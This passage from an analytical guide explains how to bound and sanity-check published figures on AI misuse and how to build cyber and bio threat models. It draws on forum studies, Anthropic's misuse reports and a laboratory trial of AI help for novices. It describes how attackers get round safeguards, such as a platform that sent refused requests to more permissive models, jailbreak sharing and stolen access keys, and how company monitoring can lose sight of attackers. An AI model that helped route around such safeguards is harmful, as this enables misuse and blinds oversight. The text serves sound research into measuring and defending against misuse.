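When nobody knows the right correction, researchers can calculate the lowest and highest values consistent with the evidence. Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 33% of 380 records in which an AI agent had supposedly acted, but in some of those records it was debatable whether the agent had acted at all. Resolving every doubtful case to lower the share gave 27%, and resolving every one to raise it gave 42%. This range reflects uncertainty about the doubtful cases rather than sampling error, so narrowing it would require better evidence about those cases, not more records of the same kind.

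Researchers can also bound the error from the 4chan study's celebrity classifier. Gemini classified 88 of 100 test images correctly, but Cui and colleagues don't report which way the 12 mistakes went. If the test images were typical, the true share of non-celebrities could be anywhere from about 44%, if all 12 were celebrities whom Gemini took for ordinary people, to about 68%, if all 12 were the reverse. The claim that private individuals are the majority is therefore less certain than the reported 55.8% suggests, but even 44% is about three times the 14% on MrDeepFakes.

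The instructions to Gemini give some reason to suspect the lower end. They list professional lighting as a sign of a celebrity and messy backgrounds as a sign of an ordinary person, so Gemini might well label an influencer in a bedroom selfie as an ordinary person.

Sensitivity analysis changes one assumption at a time to see how much the answer moves. For the banned hacking accounts, assume that the first-half figure of 33.5% was correct, and then vary how much better Anthropic became at finding or selecting risky accounts relative to others:

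| Change in the detection ratio | True share in the second half |
|---|---|
| None | 56.1% |
| 1.5-fold rise | 46.0% |
| 2-fold rise | 39.0% |
| 2.5-fold rise | About 33.5%, so no real increase |
| 3-fold rise | 29.9%, so a real fall |

A 2.5-fold change in one year is large, but it isn't absurd for a company that was improving its detection and writing up only the cases it knew well. Some of the rise was probably real, but the published figures can't show whether the real increase was 20 percentage points or five.

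Researchers can also check a result by leaving out one source at a time. When Kumar and colleagues removed each of the ten largest websites from their registry in turn, the 24% figure for real harm ranged from 23% to 31%. The margin of error around the 24% figure ran from 20% to 29% when they treated every record as independent. Records from the same website tend to resemble each other, so they also treated each website's records as a block, which widened the range to 15–38%.

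Few misuse studies do this for individual people, although they should. On the 4chan board, 61 users who posted under a name contributed about a fifth of the items, and one of them contributed 780. If all 61 had posted only items about private individuals, private individuals would account for 44% of everyone else's items. If they had posted only items about celebrities, private individuals would account for 70%. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, and Cui and colleagues could calculate it from their data.

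### When one answer decides the total

Estimates of financial loss are particularly easy to distort because a few victims lose far more than the rest. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, researchers at Microsoft, explained the problem in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011). In a survey of 1,000 people that represents 200 million adults, each respondent stands for 200,000 adults. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the estimate.

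Suppose a survey asks 10,000 people about AI romance fraud, and 50 say they were victims. Of these, 49 report losing $1,000 each, and one reports losing $400,000. Scaled up to 250 million adults, the total is about $11.2 billion. Without that one person it would be $1.2 billion, and if she had typed an extra zero by mistake, the right figure would be $2.2 billion. Errors like this don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero to offset one that is too high.

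A bigger survey helps less than one might expect, because it is also more likely to include someone with a larger loss, real or invented. Researchers should instead call back the people who reported the largest losses and ask for bank records. They should also publish the median loss and the share of the total that comes from the few largest answers.

Complaint totals aren't scaled up from a sample, but their averages can still be misleading. The complaints mentioning AI that the FBI received in 2025 had an average loss of about $40,000. If a few investors lost millions, the typical victim lost much less than that.

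### A checklist for a published percentage

1. **What does it count?** People, accounts, posts and images can give very different shares, even on one website in one month.
2. **What is it a percentage of?** Look for the total. If the cases had to be detailed, notable or successful to get in, the total isn't everyone who misused AI.
3. **Who could never have appeared?** Check the site's rules, the search terms and the languages. No weighting can bring these people back.
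4. **Which cases were easier to find?** Try doubling the detection ratio in the formula and see whether the conclusion survives.
5. **Who applied the label, and how often were they wrong?** An accuracy of 88% means little until you know which way the mistakes went.
6. **Does a comparison change only one thing?** The venue, date, definition and unit should all match, apart from the one under study.
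7. **Where did the older figure come from?** Find it in the original paper. It may measure something else.
8. **Did detection change between the two dates?** Ask about new classifiers, new laws, news coverage and new staff.
9. **How much depends on a few people or sources?** Remove the largest one and recalculate. For money, remove the largest loss.
10. **Does the margin of error cover any of this?** It usually covers only chance, so a large and badly selected sample can have a very small one.

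## Building a threat model from incomplete evidence

Two of the best sources on AI-assisted hacking give very different impressions. Hughes and colleagues, who studied cybercrime forums up to July 2026, found no evidence of major disruption to hacking and summed up their advice to policymakers as "don't panic". In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a method of autonomous attack it had first documented in a suspected state-backed spying campaign had spread to "every class of actors we investigated". Anyone building a threat model has to decide how far these findings disagree.

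### Comparing the two sources

| | Forum study | Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People who post on forums that anyone can join | People whose misuse of Claude the company noticed, including spies and extortionists |
| Dates | November 2022 to July 2026 | December 2025 to August 2026 |
| Unit | A thread | An operation |
| Selection | Search terms, then partly random sampling | Investigators' choice of notable and novel cases |
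| Incentive | Academic credit, in a paper that criticises AI hype | Showing that its models are powerful and its investigators vigilant |

The main forum sample ended on 10 December 2025, so nearly all of it predates Anthropic's cases. Only the 2026 update covers the same months, and the researchers read just 575 threads for it.

Anthropic has the more obvious commercial interest, but academics have expectations too. Ben Collier, one of the forum study's three authors, had already co-written a paper arguing that the cybercrime underground rarely invents new technology, and the forum study reached a similar conclusion. To its credit, the study also reports results that don't suit a critical paper, such as evidence that AI companies' safeguards work and the rush to Claude in 2026.

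### What conflicts and what doesn't

Hughes and colleagues imagined two futures for cybercrime. In one, a single person can run a "crime-gang-in-a-box", with AI doing the work of the other members. In the other, criminals use AI for some coding and routine tasks, and their businesses stay much the same. Activity on the forums mostly resembled the second future, with what they call "glimmers" of the first.

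Several of Anthropic's cases look more like the first. A French-speaking hacktivist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14 of them. In another operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. Both accounts can be true, because a few such attackers could be active while thousands of forum members use Claude to build websites that get no visitors.

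The two sources also agree on some points. Anthropic says its cases involved familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and that people still chose the targets and decided how to make money. It also says a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so an attack can do great damage without being autonomous. Both sources describe sellers of fake access to Claude. Hughes and colleagues saw forum members complaining about them, and Anthropic investigated a group that secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model while stealing their passwords. This agreement makes the shared findings somewhat more credible because the evidence came from different places.

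The sources conflict over how much skill attackers need. Anthropic says that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" and that defenders should assume any motivated person can get these capabilities. Hughes and colleagues found beginners complaining in 2026 that they couldn't get anything useful out of AI, and concluded that doing so still takes substantial expertise.

Anthropic's cases don't settle whether AI lets amateurs do expert work. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that hunted for unknown software flaws were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The logs show what the hacktivist did with Claude, but not what he could have done without it. The cases are better evidence that AI lets one skilled person do the work of a team than that it makes up for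 a lack of skill.

The forum evidence on beginners also has a weakness, because those who succeed have less reason to post a complaint. Researchers could test the disagreement directly by giving beginners and experienced hackers the same practice network, letting half of each group use AI, and measuring how far each person gets.

### How threat models go wrong

Treating vivid cases as typical makes a threat look more common than it is. Dupont and colleagues cite a report from MIT's business school that claimed AI was involved in 80% of ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment). Experienced security specialists quickly debunked the claim. Readers could likewise take Anthropic's five case studies of potentially dangerous biology as typical, but the company also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions. It found roughly 35 research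 efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Vivid cases can also make other threats look smaller by drawing attention away from them. Hughes and colleagues consider the use of AI for harassment, particularly of women, more urgent than its effect on traditional cybercrime. A threat model built from reports of spying might leave out harassment.

If unskilled offenders are easier to catch, a threat model based on the offenders who were caught will underestimate what others can do. Anthropic makes this point about biology, where a user who openly states a wish to cause harm is probably not very sophisticated, while a capable one can present the work as vaccine research. But skilled offenders can be careless too. One extortionist built a system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for hidden passwords and keys, yet exposed his own server's address and several of his own access codes.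 Investigators should therefore record offenders' technical skill separately from their ability to avoid detection.

People who run open-weight models privately don't appear in any company's logs, which makes misuse look rarer than it is and can make safeguards look more effective than they are. Anthropic investigated a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. Its developer added a feature that sent requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. A refusal in Anthropic's logs would look like a success even if another model then answered the user.

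Treating a laboratory demonstration as evidence that criminals have adopted a technique makes the present threat look larger. Researchers may have shown that a chatbot can write a convincing scam, but criminals may not use one if they already have a script that works.

Old findings usually understate the threat, because models have improved since. Hughes and colleagues have data up to July 2026, but they support their argument with a study of AI tools from early 2025, which slowed experienced programmers by 19%. Dupont and colleagues' forum data, from January to July 2025, have the same problem, and *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes them as probably out of date.

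Changes in how criminals use AI can also make a finding obsolete. None of the scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed up to 2025 knew of a scam that AI ran from start to finish. In April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas chatting with at least 25,000 people on a network of dating apps. The operators still needed real people for video calls, but Claude held many of the conversations by itself. The network belonged to an app company that charged for messages, not a scam compound, so the case doesn't disprove the earlier finding, but researchers can no longer safely assume that humans hold the conversations.

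An old finding can also exaggerate a threat. A jailbreak that worked in 2023 is weak evidence that a model with newer safeguards is vulnerable, and forum members complain that jailbreaks now stop working within days.

These errors affect different parts of the threat model, so they don't cancel out. Overestimating how many people attack hospitals doesn't correct an underestimate of how skilled the most capable attackers are.

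### The argument over laboratory evidence

Hughes and colleagues call laboratory experiments a poor guide to what criminals adopt. They draw a comparison with Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing adjacent memory. Researchers have shown that Rowhammer works, but criminals hardly ever use it. A technique that experienced researchers can carry out in a well-funded laboratory may be too difficult for a forum member or cost more than the old method it would replace.

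Proponents of laboratory evidence argue that some harms are too serious to wait for. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, warns against relying on would-be attackers' lack of laboratory experience, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If this is right, researchers who wait for a documented attack before adding biological misuse to a threat model will add it too late.

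A milder version of this argument applies to hacking. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same ability as finding one to exploit. Tests of defenders' tools can therefore indicate what attackers may soon be able to do. These tests can overstate the AI's ability if they have no live defenders to fight back. Tests of free tools can also understate the danger, because skilled attackers may have better ones.

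Both sides are right about different decisions. The forum researchers' objection is a good reason not to estimate the number of AI-assisted thefts from bank accounts from a laboratory test, but it isn't a good reason to delay protecting against a new pathogen. With phishing, society can wait to measure what happens and then adjust, because each failure does limited damage and there are plenty of cases to learn from.

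### What 153 novices in a laboratory can show

The largest public trial of AI assistance in a biology laboratory shows what experiments add to written tests. Models had already done very well on written tests before the trial. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay published by METR (2026) and written by someone who worked on the trial. But nobody knew how much that would help a beginner do laboratory work.

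For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main measure was how many completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

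Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. Too few people in either group finished to tell whether AI made a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' completion rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%. The researchers calculated that a trial like this would have only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success.

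Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. People with AI were more likely to grow cells successfully (68.8% against 55.3%), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers also combined all five tasks in the study and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results.

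The measured effect was much larger in work done only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a range of 2.63 to 6.87. That range doesn't overlap with the one from the laboratory work. But accuracy on a written problem and success at a laboratory bench are different outcomes, so researchers shouldn't use the larger figure to model the threat from someone who has to keep cells alive.

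The trial's findings also may not hold for newer models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chats and found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA, so participants' clumsiness was not the only thing holding them back. Models from 2026 were more accurate, and a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect. But better advice doesn't guarantee success, so only a new trial could measure the difference.

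Even a perfect trial of this kind would reveal little about offenders. The participants, mostly undergraduates, were paid by the hour and had no wish to hurt anyone. They had a fully equipped laboratory, and the models' safety classifiers were off. An offender would have to obtain the materials and avoid attention, which the trial left out. But he could work at night, ask a friend for help or spend two years on it, while participants weren't allowed to study outside the sessions. Nobody can tell from the trial whether these differences would make an offender more or less successful than a participant.

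The trial also tested novices, whereas Anthropic's five biology cases involved working scientists. The company doesn't say that the scientists intended harm, so they may not have been misusing AI. If some were, the relevant question would be how much AI helps an expert.

A simple formula shows where the trial fits into a threat model:

expected harm = number of people who try × chance that each succeeds × harm from a success

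Hong and colleagues' result helps estimate only the middle term, and only for some of the steps an attacker would need. The first term depends on how many people want to cause such harm, which no experiment with volunteers can measure. Forecasters seem to allow for this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. That is still an opinion, and forecasters aren't always right. Before they learned the trial's results, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

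### When researchers find nothing

The forum study's most reassuring findings are absences, such as the lack of any credible account of AI finding a new vulnerability. But finding no example in 300 random threads still allows a rate of about 1%, because at that rate the chance of missing them all would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

That 5% chance corresponds to the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing 3 by the number of threads approximates the limit. If readers recognised only half of the examples they saw, the limit would rise to about 2%. Neither limit covers people who never post.

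Hughes and colleagues argue that a useful method should produce a visible market, which is a better argument than one based on sample size. The more likely such a market was to appear, the more its absence should change a researcher's mind.

Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that criminals widely use AI to run botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. If widespread use would create a visible market 80% of the time, finding no such market should lower her estimate to about 17%. If widespread use would create one only 20% of the time, her estimate should fall only to about 44%.

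The lower figure may sometimes be closer. Anthropic found several groups using PentAGI, a free program that coordinates AI agents in an attack, or tools derived from it. Anyone can download PentAGI, so attackers don't need to buy it on a forum. Hughes and colleagues noticed something similar when forum members asked for bots that behave like people online. No market developed because ordinary companies' AI agents could already do much of the job, and other members told the people asking to use those agents. In that case, the lack of a market was a sign that the technology was easy to get.

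Researchers need to be just as cautious about what is absent from company data. Anthropic says most of the propaganda it found on Claude attracted little or no real engagement. But it often catches propaganda operations while people are still preparing them and bans the accounts, so the low engagement doesn't show how well those operations would have done if they had continued.

### Whether attackers will disappear from view

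*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that evidence about attackers will get worse. It lists six sources: tests of what models can do, AI tools that defenders use to find flaws, free hacking tools, underground forums, investigations after attacks, and AI companies' logs. The logs give the clearest view of how attackers use AI, and the essay predicts that attackers will leave company-hosted models if any of three things happens:

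- Open-weight models become about as cost-effective.
- Safeguards become too restrictive for attackers to work with.
- Most attacks no longer need the most capable models.

This is plausible, and the platform that redirected virologists' requests is an example of the second condition. But much of the evidence up to the summer of 2026 points the other way. Forum members took up Claude in large numbers that year. They had been sharing jailbreaks for open-weight models but found those models slower and much less useful. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Even when Anthropic's safeguards blocked a researcher's bird flu work on its better models, the researcher stayed and spent weeks using the company's weakest models.

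A company can also lose visibility into attackers who keep using its models. The hacktivist ran his campaign for a month on stolen access keys and mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners, so Anthropic's logs recorded his prompts under other people's names. The virologists' platform used an arrangement under which the provider doesn't keep customers' conversations.

If visibility declines, published figures could be badly misleading. Suppose a company detects 10% of 1,000 attacks one year and 5% of 1,500 the next. Its count will fall from 100 to 75 while the number of attacks rises by half. Readers would see the same fall if better safeguards had led attackers to give up crime.

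Evidence from outside the AI companies could distinguish between these explanations. Investigators who recover an attacker's files can often see which model the attacker used, and decoy systems can record attacks regardless of the model used. If the share of such attacks using company-hosted models stayed steady for two years, the essay's prediction would look too pessimistic. If it fell sharply, threat models would have to rely more on laboratory tests, which are a flawed guide to adoption.

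### Putting the claims in a table

A threat model is easier to correct when each claim has its own row in a table. The researcher first words each claim narrowly enough for evidence to contradict it. For example, evidence could contradict "most criminals who hack now use autonomous agents", but "AI is transforming cybercrime" is too vague to test. The next columns record who made the claim, which people or cases the evidence covers, and the best alternative explanation for that evidence. The researcher then rates their confidence in the claim as worded and names an observation that would change the rating, preferably before anyone looks for it.

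Confidence in the claim about most criminals who hack should be low, because the nearest evidence is Anthropic's statement about every class of actor, and the company's preference for novel cases could explain why so many of those cases involved agents. A count of all the hacking accounts that Anthropic banned, with the share that used agents, would be a good start, although it would cover only one company's service.

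| Claim | Source | Population | Rival explanation | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum members use AI mainly for ordinary coding and high-volume schemes | Hughes and colleagues | People who post on open forums, to July 2026 | Successful hackers keep quiet | High for posters, low for everyone else | Many detailed accounts of AI-run break-ins in a new random sample |
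| Some groups use AI agents to carry out large parts of an attack | Anthropic, and files recovered after the Mexican government breach | A small number of known operations | The company overstates how much the AI did alone | High | Recovered files showing that people did most of the work |
| Most criminals who hack now use autonomous agents | An overreading of Anthropic | Cases chosen for novelty | Selection | Low | The share using agents among all banned hacking accounts, and among attacks on decoys |
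| AI lets beginners carry out sophisticated attacks | Anthropic | Operators whose earlier skills are mostly unknown | They were already capable | Low | A trial comparing beginners with and without AI on a practice network |
| Mid-2025 AI gave novices at most modest help with difficult laboratory work | Hong and colleagues | Paid volunteers in Boston | The trial was too small to detect a larger effect | Moderate for those models, low for newer ones | A larger trial with current models |
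| Criminals rarely use AI to run botnets | Hughes and colleagues | People who post on open forums | Free or private tools make a market unnecessary | Low to moderate | Seized botnet servers with records of AI agents managing them |
| Company logs will reveal less about attackers | *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* | Attackers who use hosted models | Attackers keep preferring the best models | Moderate | A steady share of hosted models, with traceable accounts, in recovered attacks |

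Different decisions depend on different rows. A hospital deciding whether to prepare for an attack by AI agents needs only the second row, because one capable group is enough to seriously damage it. A police force deciding how many officers to move from ordinary fraud to AI-run hacking needs to know how common such attacks are, and the evidence for the third row is too weak to justify moving many.
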